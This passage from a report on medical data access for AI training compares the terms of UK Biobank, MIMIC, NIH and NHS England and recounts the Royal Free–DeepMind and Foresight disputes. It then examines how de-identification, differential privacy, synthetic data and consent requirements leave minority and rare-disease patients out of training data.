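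Kennedys also recommends audit rights, compensation for losses, and a right to terminate if the developer trains models beyond the agreed purpose. Without an audit right, the hospital would probably not discover such a breach, because a finished model doesn't include a list of the scans used to train it.

### Four holders compared

Access terms differ a great deal between data holders. UK Biobank has the volunteer data described earlier. MIMIC is a set of hospital records from Boston, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hold genetic data from many studies. NHS England holds records on nearly everyone who uses the health service in England.

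| Holder | Where developers use the data | Sending data to online language models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | On its own cloud platform | Not allowed, since data must stay on the platform | No exports when the platform reopened in 2026; output checks to follow |
| MIMIC | On their own computers | Only through services that neither keep nor review the data | To be shared under the same agreement as the data |
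| NIH genomic data | On systems that meet a federal security standard | Public AI tools not allowed | Generative models not to be shared, or kept after the project |
| NHS England | Mainly in its secure environment | Not allowed from the secure environment | Depends on the project; Foresight had to stay inside |

#### UK Biobank

UK Biobank used to send data to approved researchers, whose institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement. It later switched to a cloud platform. In April 2026, someone offered data from 500,000 participants for sale on a Chinese website, as Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reports. The data had originally gone to three research institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). The data contained no names, but UK Biobank's *Oversight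 Committee Report* (2026) found that someone had taken the data off the platform in breach of the agreement.

The platform had evidently not prevented this, although the contract prohibited it. UK Biobank stopped all access, including for researchers who had done nothing wrong. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, it acknowledged serious consequences for their work. The committee recommended a dedicated security team, an external review of all systems and automatic controls against downloads of participant-level data, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a genetics and fertility charity. The committee also wanted UK Biobank to remove data that researchers had already exported.

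The platform began reopening in phases in September 2026 under stricter terms, according to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* announcement. At first, researchers could not download even their results. A manual checking system with limited capacity was due later that year, followed by an automated one by early 2027. Institutions get access only if they have completed their training and annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects. UK Biobank expects the last deadline for deleting older copies to fall in early 2027.

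The export check matters most to AI developers. UK Biobank wants software that can distinguish files of results from files containing participants' data. A table of accuracy figures should be easy to classify, but a trained neural network is a large file of numbers that a reviewer cannot read, so it may well be among the last types of file the software can approve.

#### MIMIC

MIMIC is much easier to obtain. It contains intensive care and emergency records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and its 2020 release covered more than 65,000 intensive care admissions. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (Khaled, Sabir and colleagues, 2025) reports that access is free for research, but each researcher must sign a data use agreement and complete a privacy course. They can then download the files from PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC.

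The MIMIC data-use agreement forbids researchers to identify patients or share their access, and asks those who publish to make their code available. Researchers can train models on their own machines, combine MIMIC with other datasets and keep working without being charged for computing time. This convenience helps explain why so much medical AI starts with data from patients at one American hospital.

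Language models created a problem that was not foreseen when the original agreement was written. A researcher who pastes a doctor's note into ChatGPT sends it to another company. In 2023 PhysioNet warned that this breaks the agreement's ban on sharing, and that sending notes through a programming interface can break it too. It pointed researchers to cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, provided they switch off human review of the text they send. Researchers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, which avoids sending the notes to another company.

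PhysioNet asks researchers to treat models trained on the data as sensitive and to share them under the same terms as the data. But for years anyone has been able to download ClinicalBERT, a 2019 language model trained on MIMIC notes, without signing an agreement.

#### The National Institutes of Health

For controlled-access genomic data, a researcher describes a project, their institution signs a data use certification, and an NIH committee decides whether the project fits the participants' consent. In 2025 the NIH told approved users not to share generative AI models trained on these data, or the models' parameters, and not to keep them after the project ends. It was concerned that the models might reproduce some of their training data. The NIH also treats entering the data into a public AI tool as unauthorised sharing.

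A university team can therefore build a generative model of human genomes and publish a paper about it, but cannot give the model to a hospital. The team also loses the model when the project closes. This is harsher than a deletion clause that covers only the data, because to get the model back, the team would have to apply for the records again and repeat the training.

In 2025, the NIH also raised its computer security requirements for applicants, which large universities can meet more easily than small clinics. The same year, it barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled-access databases. These rules are meant to protect national security as well as privacy, and researchers in the excluded countries cannot test their models on the NIH's data.

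#### NHS England

NHS England uses a general contract with each organisation and a separate data sharing agreement for each project. The agreement states the purpose, the datasets, the people responsible and whether the recipient may share the data further. A public register lists approved uses, and an independent group advises on applications. Companies can also apply. Minutes from August 2025 (NHS England, 2025) include a request by the research firm Evidera, with an American subsidiary of the Japanese drug company Takeda as the data controller.

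NHS England increasingly gives access to data through its Secure Data Environment rather than by sending files. Its charges are meant to cover the cost of the service. The main limitation for AI is that one agreement can involve datasets that the NHS collected under different legal directions, so a developer may have permission to use hospital records for several diseases but GP records under the same agreement only for COVID-19 research.

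### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The best-known British dispute over a data-access agreement involved the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, and DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. In September 2015 the trust agreed to share records with DeepMind, which was building Streams, a phone app to warn doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). Streams used a formula that the NHS already had, rather than AI.

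The trust transferred identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients, including up to five years of their history. Most did not have acute kidney injury. The trust argued that any patient might develop it, so the app needed everyone's past results. It also argued that patients had implicitly consented because Streams supported their own care. Hardly any patients knew of the agreement until *New Scientist* published it in April 2016.

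The agreement was fairly protective on paper. Google could not use the records in the rest of its business, a third party had to store them in the United Kingdom, and DeepMind had to delete its copy when the agreement expired. The trust and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a more detailed contract in November 2016.

In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner found that the trust had broken data protection law. The Commissioner accepted that the Streams app could help patients, but found that patients would not have expected the trust to use their records to test it. The trust had not told them enough, and it had not shown that testing required 1.6 million records. The Commissioner did not fine the trust, but required it to establish a proper legal basis for any future tests, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. In 2018 the audit found that the trust's use of the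 app at that time was lawful. A later court claim on behalf of the patients failed, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result in December 2024. Google had retired the app in 2021.

The regulator objected to the transfer itself, not to a leak or a sale. A ban on onward use could not justify using records for a purpose that patients had no reason to expect. The case explains some of the caution developers now meet. A hospital lawyer who remembers it will ask why a company needs so many records, and a developer who answers that a larger dataset represents patients better will need evidence.

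### Foresight

The Foresight dispute, ten years later, was about whether COVID-19 data could be used to train a general model. The conditions were almost the opposite of those in the earlier case. The data stayed in an NHS environment, the researchers came from universities, and the companies that supplied computing power could not see the records.

Foresight treats a patient's history as a sequence of events and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Foresight* (2022) describes an early version that used records from two London hospital trusts and from MIMIC-III, an American dataset. The code is public but the trusts' records are not, so another team could repeat the American part of the work far more easily than the British part.

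The national version needed far more data. In 2020 the NHS began collecting coded histories from GP practices to support its pandemic response. A research consortium gained umbrella approval to use these and other records for studies of COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. Its data centre, named after the British Heart Foundation, belonged to Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research institute. The approval let individual projects analyse linked records remotely, according to a funding call from HDR UK (2023).

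Researchers at King's College London and University College London used this route. The project's register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, lists 29 datasets, including GP records, dispensed medicines, and maternity and mental health data. It describes a model of patient histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the model is also meant to predict a wide range of outcomes for people of all backgrounds and with all diseases. That aim fits poorly with a permission limited to one disease.

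The team announced the project publicly in May 2025. By then, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the model had learned from records on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The case study presents this breadth as a way to study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets miss, but the team considered the data "broad but shallow" because the records lacked doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

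#### The objections

GPs are controllers of their patients' records, but their representatives said they had not known about Foresight. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported the pause on 4 June.

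The British Heart Foundation, which supported the project, said its safeguards included rigorous approvals, public involvement and strict NHS control over the data and the model. It also acknowledged that the permission covered only COVID-related research, and that the team hoped to widen it.

The privacy campaign group medConfidential argued that the approvals had bypassed NHS England's own process. Its complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), points out that the public register marked the umbrella project's 49 datasets "sub-licensing: no". Yet a board run by HDR UK had approved individual projects. medConfidential found no sign in the published minutes that NHS England's advisory group or the panel representing GPs had reviewed Foresight.

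Minutes from June 2025 published by NHS England (2025) list HDR UK as the applicant for the umbrella project and 16 universities as the controllers. A GP could not have told from that list who had decided to train an AI model.

medConfidential is hostile to HDR UK, and its account of motives deserves caution. But it cites minutes for one important point. NHS England ended the separate approval route in June 2025 and sent pending projects to its advisory group, which did not support most of them at first. That makes it difficult to maintain that HDR UK's board had applied an equivalent standard.

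#### What happened afterwards

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has disclosed little about Foresight. Its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that it withheld some of its correspondence with NHS England about the project when asked for it. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted the description of Foresight as a COVID-19 project. medConfidential disputes the finding about HDR UK because the Foresight team's August 2026 preprint tells people who want the data to contact HDR UK first. A contact address is weak evidence of who legally controlled the records, but HDR UK's role in approving projects is stronger.

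According to the preprint, which medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had begun to measure how accurately these predicted. They had not asked to export any results before the pause, so nobody outside the environment could examine the findings. The project was still on hold when medConfidential wrote about the preprint.

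The rules on the GP data have since changed, but the change would not restart Foresight. In February 2026, NHS England (2026) announced that these records could also go to approved studies whose participants had given explicit consent. This helps UK Biobank, whose volunteers are not typical of the population, but a project that wants records on everyone in England cannot ask 57 million people for explicit consent.

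The GPs had a strong case that the records were being used beyond their agreed purpose. They had supplied them for an emergency, and keeping the data on a secure computer did not extend that agreement to broader uses. But the pause stopped work on one of the few medical models trained on data from nearly a whole country's population. Meanwhile, smaller and less representative datasets remain available, because their holders can give permission without reopening the dispute over GP records.

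### What the controls protect, and what access costs

Patients and data holders want these controls because medical records can still identify people after names are removed. medConfidential's complaint gives the example of a woman with three or more children, whose delivery dates are almost certainly a unique combination. Anyone who knows those dates could find her record and read the rest of her history. Keeping the data in a secure environment makes such a search easier to detect and limits how many people could try it.

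The controls also protect researchers who follow the rules. The UK Biobank breach interrupted everyone's work, including at institutions that weren't involved. The platform was closed from April until September 2026, and UK Biobank extended all projects by six months. It also postponed new data until the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). A student with one year of funding left may benefit little from longer data access if their salary isn't extended too.

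People disagree more about how much control a trained model needs. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) proposes that researchers test models inside the environment and release only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That works for findings that can be stated in a sentence, but a model that detects tumours in scans can't be summarised that way, and doctors need the model itself. The NHS could run it on its own systems without giving developers a copy, but then patients in other countries wouldn't benefit from it.

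Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their exports manually would take about 80 full-time staff. If each of those staff works 150 hours a month, that is roughly two and a half hours of checking per researcher each month. This workload explains the plan to automate the checks, although a program that wrongly approves one file could release data on half a million people.

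Approval can be quick when a project fits an existing agreement. Foresight's register entry lists a start date of 3 December 2023 and an approval date of 22 December, less than three weeks later. The approval was quick because it went through an umbrella process, which NHS England later abandoned. By June 2026 the pause had lasted a year, so a slower initial review might have saved the researchers time.

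MIMIC is free to access, and in the early 2020s UK Biobank's standard fee was £3,000 to £9,000 for three years, depending on the types of data, plus computing charges. That fee is minor for a drug company, but a small hospital that wants to check whether a commercial model suits its own patients also has to find staff who can complete the application and work on the platform.

The UK government hopes that a single Health Data Research Service will spare developers from applying to several NHS bodies for the same patients' records. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, will invest up to £600 million in the service, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* (2025). The service would still need permission to use the GP data for purposes other than COVID-19, and GPs have already objected when they learned of a new use from a press release.

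## What does de-identification remove from the data?

Deleting patients' names before sharing their records removes almost nothing a model needs. But an age, a postcode and an admission date can together identify someone, and a model may need all three. The hospital can delete such details, merge them into broader categories, or delete the entire records of patients who stand out. Deleting entire records lowers those patients' chance s in the selection formula, while the other two methods keep them in the dataset with less information about each. How much the hospital must remove depends on the legal standard it wants to meet.

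### The GDPR's test for anonymity

A chest scan always relates to a patient, so the company's 200,000 scans are anonymous only if no one could realistically identify the patients. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, a person is identifiable even without a name if someone can distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

A method of identification counts unless it is impossible, takes disproportionate time and money, or is illegal. Even an illegal method counts if there is good evidence that someone is likely to use it. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal ban, because the parties to a contract can change or ignore it. So the hospital cannot make the scans anonymous just by having the company promise not to identify anyone. In the draft, the EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, so data may lose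 their anonymity over time.

The draft sets out three criteria for testing a dataset:

- No record isolation: no patient has a unique combination of values.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own record. Learning that smokers get more lung cancer is allowed, even though it tells us something about every smoker in the dataset.

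Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to investigate further. Detailed medical records will often fail the first criterion, because the more values a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. The hospital then has to show that nobody who might obtain the file could connect a unique record to a person.

One identifiable patient can bring a whole file under the GDPR. A hospital could release most records as anonymous and share the unusual ones separately under stricter conditions, but deleting the unusual ones is less work. Anonymising is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception before it starts.

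These guidelines replace advice from 2014. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) set up a "sprint team" to finish them by the summer and adopted the draft on 7 July. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October. The text was still a draft in early December.

### EDPS v SRB

The EU's highest court confirmed in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case arose from the 2017 collapse of the bank Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation and sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed that it should have.

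The SRB won in a lower court in 2023, but the Court of Justice of the European Union set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The Court explains in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) that pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying people, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. But the SRB could identify the people who commented when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The judgment interprets the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does.

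The ruling could let hospitals keep more detail in the data they share with independent recipients. This doesn't extend to processors, because the EDPB assesses whether their copies are anonymous from the hospital's position. Fewer people could try to identify patients when a hospital gives ten researchers access to a secure processing environment than when it publishes a file that anyone can download, including journalists and criminals. The hospital may therefore not need to delete as many unusual patients' records. The draft guidelines warn that access restrictions alone don't make data anonymous, but the restrictions do affect which means of identification are realistic.

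### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish data protection authority, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because its parameters can retain information about people in the training set. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every one of those people, there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting their data directly from the model and of the model revealing their data in response to queries. Authorities have to assess this case by case.

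The risk varies with the type of model and who can use it. A chest-scan model that outputs only the probability of a tumour gives an attacker much less information than a language model that can write out whole notes. But an attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set (membership inference). If all the training patients had lung cancer, the scan's presence there would reveal the patient's diagnosis. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

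A company also has a practical reason to show that its model is anonymous. The EDPB says that if the finished model is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use. If the model still contains personal data, a hospital that wants to use it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

### The American list

US hospitals have a simpler option. Under the "Safe Harbor" rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), they can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and full-face photographs. Guidance from the US health department, HHS, lists these identifiers and describes an alternative, in which a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. Data de-identified by either method are no longer subject to HIPAA's privacy rule.

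Safe Harbor removes detail about dates, old age and location. Hospitals may keep the year of an event but not the day or month. They must combine all ages over 89 into one "90 or older" category, so a model cannot distinguish a patient of 91 from one of 104. They may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if that area has more than 20,000 people. Otherwise, they must change those digits to 000. In the 2000 census, 17 areas fell below that limit, several of them in rural Wyoming and New Mexico. Patients from those areas remain in the data, but a developer cannot check whether the model works for them.

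These rules considerably reduce the risk of re-identification. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and a five-digit postcode uniquely identify more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three digits of the postcode uniquely identify about 0.04%.

Diagnoses and ethnicity are not on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove, so a hospital can keep a rare disease in the file unless it actually knows that the remaining details could identify the patient. Knowing about studies of re-identification does not count. A European hospital, however, has to consider current re-identification techniques, including linking its data to other datasets. A file that complies with Safe Harbor may therefore still be personal data under the GDPR.

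*Dying in Darkness*, a paper about data on American Indian and Alaska Native communities, notes that some American hospitals insist on de-identifying records for research even where HIPAA's research exception does not require it. The paper argues that de-identification in public health can harm individuals and groups more than it protects them.

### How small groups disappear

Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA requires a minimum group size, but many data holders set one. Under k-anonymity, every record must share its combination of potentially identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If k is 10 and those details are age band, sex and area, each patient must match at least nine others on all three. Where a group is too small, the holder can merge categories or remove records. HHS explains the method but does not recommend a value for k.

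Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 95% in ethnic group A and 5% in group B. They are spread evenly over 100 combinations of age, sex and area, so each combination contains 95 patients from A and 5 from B. The hospital treats ethnicity as an identifying detail too, and removes the records of patients who share their ethnicity, age, sex and area with too few others to make a group of 10. This removes all 500 patients in group B and none in group A. The dataset shrinks by only 5%, but weighting can't restore group B because none of its records remain.

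Small changes to the example give very different results:

| Change to the example | Patients from B in each cell | Patients from B who remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 of 500 |
| Minimum cell size of 5 | 5 | 500 of 500 |
| Combinations merged into 50 | 10 | 500 of 500 |
| 100,000 patients instead of 10,000 | 50 | 5,000 of 5,000 |
| Ethnicity deleted from the file | Not recorded | 500 of 500 |

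Deleting ethnicity keeps every patient in the training set, but nobody can then check how well the model works for group B. Merging age bands is often better, unless the disease depends strongly on age. Real groups are rarely spread evenly across a region. If most of group B lived in one city, de-identification would remove the rural patients but keep the urban ones, and a developer might assume the remaining patients are typical of the group.

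Real hospital data show a milder version of this effect. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss* applied k-anonymity to hospital stays and removed fewer than 3% of them at k = 15, but the removals were concentrated among rare diagnoses. One code for uncommon mycobacterial infections lost 78% of its records, and the code for paraplegia and tetraplegia lost 33%. The removed stays also averaged 7.4 days, compared with 6.5 for the rest, although the median was four days in both groups. An overall loss of under 3% would matter little for predicting the average length of stay, but it could ruin a model for rare infections.

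An older Canadian dataset lost more information. El Emam, Paton and colleagues (2011), in *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, prepared a national file of hospital discharges for public release. To limit the chance of correctly identifying a record to about 5%, they had to suppress a diagnosis code in up to 20% of records. The patients remained in the file, so counting them would not have shown the loss.

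Minorities can need more protection than others to reach the same level of re-identification risk. In *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025), 76% of Hispanic or Latino patients still had a risk above 5% after k-anonymisation with k = 15, compared with 35% of other patients with a recorded ethnicity. A person in a group of 15 can have a risk of 1 in 15, or 6.7%, so a data holder with a 5% limit would have to merge or remove more records. Doing so would probably remove more detail, or more people, from the Hispanic group than from the majority.

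The effect on a model is harder to predict. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) compared k-anonymity and two related methods on several fairness measures and found that the effect of suppression varied in complex ways between datasets and between characteristics such as race. Its datasets include criminal justice records, so it is only indirect evidence about medicine. A missing group is a good reason to test a model carefully, but the number of suppressed records does not show how much worse the model will be.

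### What different kinds of data lose

Clinical notes are hard to de-identify because identifying details can appear anywhere in them. Safe Harbor applies to free text as well as to coded fields, so a hospital has to find every name, date and place. It may also have to remove an occupation that identifies the patient, such as HHS's example of a former president of the state university. Software can do most of this work, but it sometimes mistakes the diagnosis "Parkinson" for a surname and deletes it.

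The software also misses some people's names more often than others'. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim et al., 2023) tested nine de-identification tools on 100 clinical note templates filled with names associated with different sexes, ethnic groups and decades. Most of the tools performed significantly better on some groups' names than on others'. A hospital that finds such errors might exclude the notes of patients whose names the software tends to miss, although the study did not test this.

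Dates matter because many models predict what happens next. If a file contains only years, a developer cannot tell whether a patient returned after three days or three months. MIMIC, the Boston dataset, moves all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the intervals, but researchers cannot see which patients were in hospital during the same week of an outbreak. An older version also disguised the ages of patients over 89 by making them appear to be about 300 years old, and a developer who doesn't notice this will train a model on false ages.

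*A real-world data challenge* describes how data holders may remove COVID-19 codes and the places where patients received care, because public reports of cases made those patients easier to identify. A researcher would then underestimate how often people had the disease and how much care they received.

A head scan includes the face. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) reconstructed faces from the brain scans of 84 volunteers and compared them with photographs. The software matched 70 of the volunteers (83%) to the correct scan. Hospitals can remove or blur the face before sharing a scan. This has little effect on a model that measures the inside of the brain, but it would remove the part of the scan that a model needs to find tumours in the eye socket or sinuses.

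Other medical signals are also distinctive. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that matched recordings from the same person with 95–99% accuracy for retinal images, 75–100% for electrocardiograms and up to 86% for glucose monitors. An attacker would still need a second recording labelled with a name, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology advises against treating retinal images as biometric identifiers in research. But the matching results make it hard to argue that a retinal image fully satisfies the EDPB's first criterion. Blurring the blood vessels until nobody could match them would also remove signs of disease.

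Genomes are probably the hardest data to de-identify. If each of 33 independent variants occurs in half the population, they produce 2³³ combinations, about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. A genome contains millions of variants, so hiding people's identities by grouping those with identical variants does not work. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* mentions removing the variants that people inherit from their parents, but says that the remaining variants may still identify them. A model also needs the inherited variants to predict inherited disease.

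*It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) points out that someone can use relatives' genetic information to identify a patient even if the relatives have no access to the dataset. For example, a person who uploads their own genome to a family history website can make a cousin easier to find. This helps explain why data holders usually keep genomes under controlled access.

Data on rare diseases are hard to de-identify because there are so few patients. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a region of two million people will have about 20 patients. Dividing them by sex and eight age bands leaves an average of 1.25 per cell, so even a minimum cell size of five would remove nearly all of them. A hospital can instead delete the region and age, or pool its patients with those of other countries, but access agreements often restrict such sharing.

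### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects patients during training instead of removing them beforehand. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. If D is a dataset, D′ is the same dataset without one person's record, and M is the training method, then for every possible set of results R:

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If we ignore δ, including a patient can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8, so the formal guarantee is much weaker at 8. The EDPB's test for inference similarly compares data produced with and without a person's record.

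Models learn through many small adjustments, each based on a batch of patients. In the usual privacy-protecting version, the developer limits how much any one patient's data can change the model, then adds random noise to the batch's combined adjustment. The limit tends to reduce the influence of unusual patients more, because the model is often most wrong about them and would otherwise learn most from them.

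The noise is also larger relative to a small group's contribution. Suppose a batch has 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B, each patient can contribute at most 1 unit, and the typical noise is 20 units. If everyone in group A pulls the model in the same direction, their combined pull is 950, or nearly 50 times the noise. Group B's combined pull is at most 50, or 2.5 times the noise. The model will therefore learn a pattern specific to group B more slowly, and may not learn it at all, because each extra round of training weakens the privacy guarantee.

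Experiments on medical data have produced different estimates of how much this reduces accuracy. For *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021) trained models on MIMIC's intensive care records and on a public collection of about 112,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple model that predicted deaths in hospital fell from 0.82 to 0.60 under strong privacy protection. The X-ray model fell from 0.84 to 0.51, barely better than guessing, even under weak protection. Large demographic groups also had a disproportionate influence on the private models' predictions.

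Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller drop in performance in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*. They used 193,311 chest X-rays from a German university hospital, and performance on the same scale fell from about 0.90 to 0.87 with ε at 7.89. Private training largely did not widen performance gaps by age, sex or other illnesses, though there were signs that performance fell more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups.

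A likely reason for the gap is that the German team started with a model already trained on public chest X-rays from Boston, so it had less to learn from the protected data. Dataset size does not explain a gap this large, since both teams had more than 100,000 X-rays. Starting with a pretrained model is sensible, but the privacy guarantee does not cover the Boston patients, and groups missing from their images would benefit less from the pretraining. The German team's result also used a fairly weak formal guarantee. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer with a suitable public dataset can add some privacy protection without losing much performance, while one working on a rare disease without such a dataset may lose a great deal.

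### Can synthetic data restore missing groups?

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates after learning the patterns in real ones. A hospital could share records of 10,000 invented patients instead of its real ones. But the EDPB does not consider synthetic data automatically anonymous, because they can still allow someone to infer facts about a person in the source data. *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) tested several generators and found that they did not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods. Some unusual patients remained exposed, and it was hard to predict which ones.

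A generator cannot recover a group that is absent from its source data. If the hospital in the earlier example suppresses all of group B's records and then trains a generator, every synthetic patient will resemble group A. Someone could label 5% of them as group B to make the shares look right, but the file would contain no information about how the disease affects group B. Even when the source data includes small groups, a generator can reproduce the overall average accurately and still copy those groups poorly. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) found that published synthetic datasets represented some subgroups less faithfully than others.

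Generated data can help when the training data includes only a few people from a group. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They then added artificial images to the classifiers' training data, including more from under-represented groups. The resulting classifiers were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups, particularly on images from new hospitals. The generators could also learn from real images without a diagnosis attached, which ordinary training would not have used.

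The gain from synthetic images depends on how varied the real examples are. A generator trained on 500 photographs of melanoma on dark skin may learn how the tumour's colour and shape vary independently and produce useful new combinations, but one trained on five photographs will mostly produce variations on five patients. A developer can tell which has happened only by testing the model on real patients from the group, so the hospital still has to share some of their records.

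## Which patients are missing when consent is required or refusal is allowed?

Consent rules exclude patients according to how they respond to a request, whereas de-identification mostly removes those with unusual records. A hospital that needs opt-in consent, as in some countries, must leave out people who refuse and people who never reply. If patients have to opt out instead, it leaves out only those who object. Either rule causes consent bias if the missing patients differ from the rest. Researchers can check for this only if they can see some data on the missing patients.

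### The Geneva hospital study

Geneva's university hospitals post a form to recent inpatients asking for "general consent", which covers the use of past, present and future data and samples in research. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, compared the adults who signed it with those who did not answer. Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own law, so the study is evidence about asking for written consent rather than about the GDPR.

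The hospitals wrote to 44,819 patients who had stayed there between April 2019 and March 2020. Of these, 10,299 (23%) agreed, 2,761 (6%) refused and 28,676 (64%) did not answer. The remaining 7% had died or no longer had a valid address. Almost four in five of those who replied agreed, and most of the patients left out of the data were left out because they did not answer.

Under hospital policy, the researchers could not analyse the records of people who had refused. The table therefore covers only the 38,975 patients who agreed or did not answer. Of these, 26.4% agreed.

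| Group | Share of patients analysed | Agreed | Share of the resulting dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss nationality | 52.4% | 32.3% | 64.0% |
| Other nationality | 47.3% | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| French speakers | 69.8% | 29.1% | 76.9% |
| Other language, form translated | 23.7% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Other language, no translation | 5.4% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Women aged 18–40 | 22.9% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Men aged 18–40 | 15.1% | 15.6% | 9.0% |
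| Women aged 60 and over | 15.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Men aged 60 and over | 13.8% | 40.0% | 20.9% |
| Cancer | 5.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Dementia | 1.9% | 19.6% | 1.4% |

The last column is calculated with the selection formula. Swiss patients made up 52.4% of those analysed, and 32.3% of them agreed, compared with 26.4% overall, so their share of the dataset is 0.524 × 32.3 / 26.4, or 64%. For some patients, age affected inclusion more than nationality did. Before the mailing there were slightly more men aged 18 to 40 than men aged 60 and over, but the dataset contains more than twice as many older men as younger men.

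After adjusting for age, illness and other factors, Bosmani and colleagues found that foreign nationals had 0.63 times the odds of agreeing that Swiss nationals had, and patients with a first language other than French had 0.76 times the odds of native French speakers. A patient in both groups had about half the odds of an otherwise similar Swiss patient whose first language was French. Patients in the richest communes also agreed more often than those in the poorest (31.6% against 23.5%).

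The letter probably caused part of the gap. The form existed in eleven languages, but the hospitals initially sent it in French and did not follow up with people who did not answer. Translated forms and a reminder might have brought in more foreign patients without a change in the law. They would probably have made less difference for patients with dementia, of whom only 143 out of 730 agreed.

### Why do most studies find higher consent rates?

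A consent rate of 23% is unusually low. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a review of 15 studies on the reuse of health records, reports an average consent rate of 84% for the 13 studies that used only an opt-in.

That average counts every person equally, so the largest studies dominate it. Three of them supplied 83% of the people, and in all three the circumstances favoured agreement. American researchers asked parents for permission at the end of a telephone interview about their children's vaccinations, when the parents had already agreed to talk. An American hospital included the consent form in its registration paperwork. In New Zealand, clinicians asked breast cancer patients in person at their first hospital visit. About 88% of the people in these three studies agreed, compared with 66% in the other ten.

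The way researchers ask makes a large difference:

| How researchers asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| In writing, during registration or intake | 90% |
| In conversation | 86% |
| By post | 57% |
| By post in Geneva | 23% |
| By post, counting silence as agreement | 96–97% |

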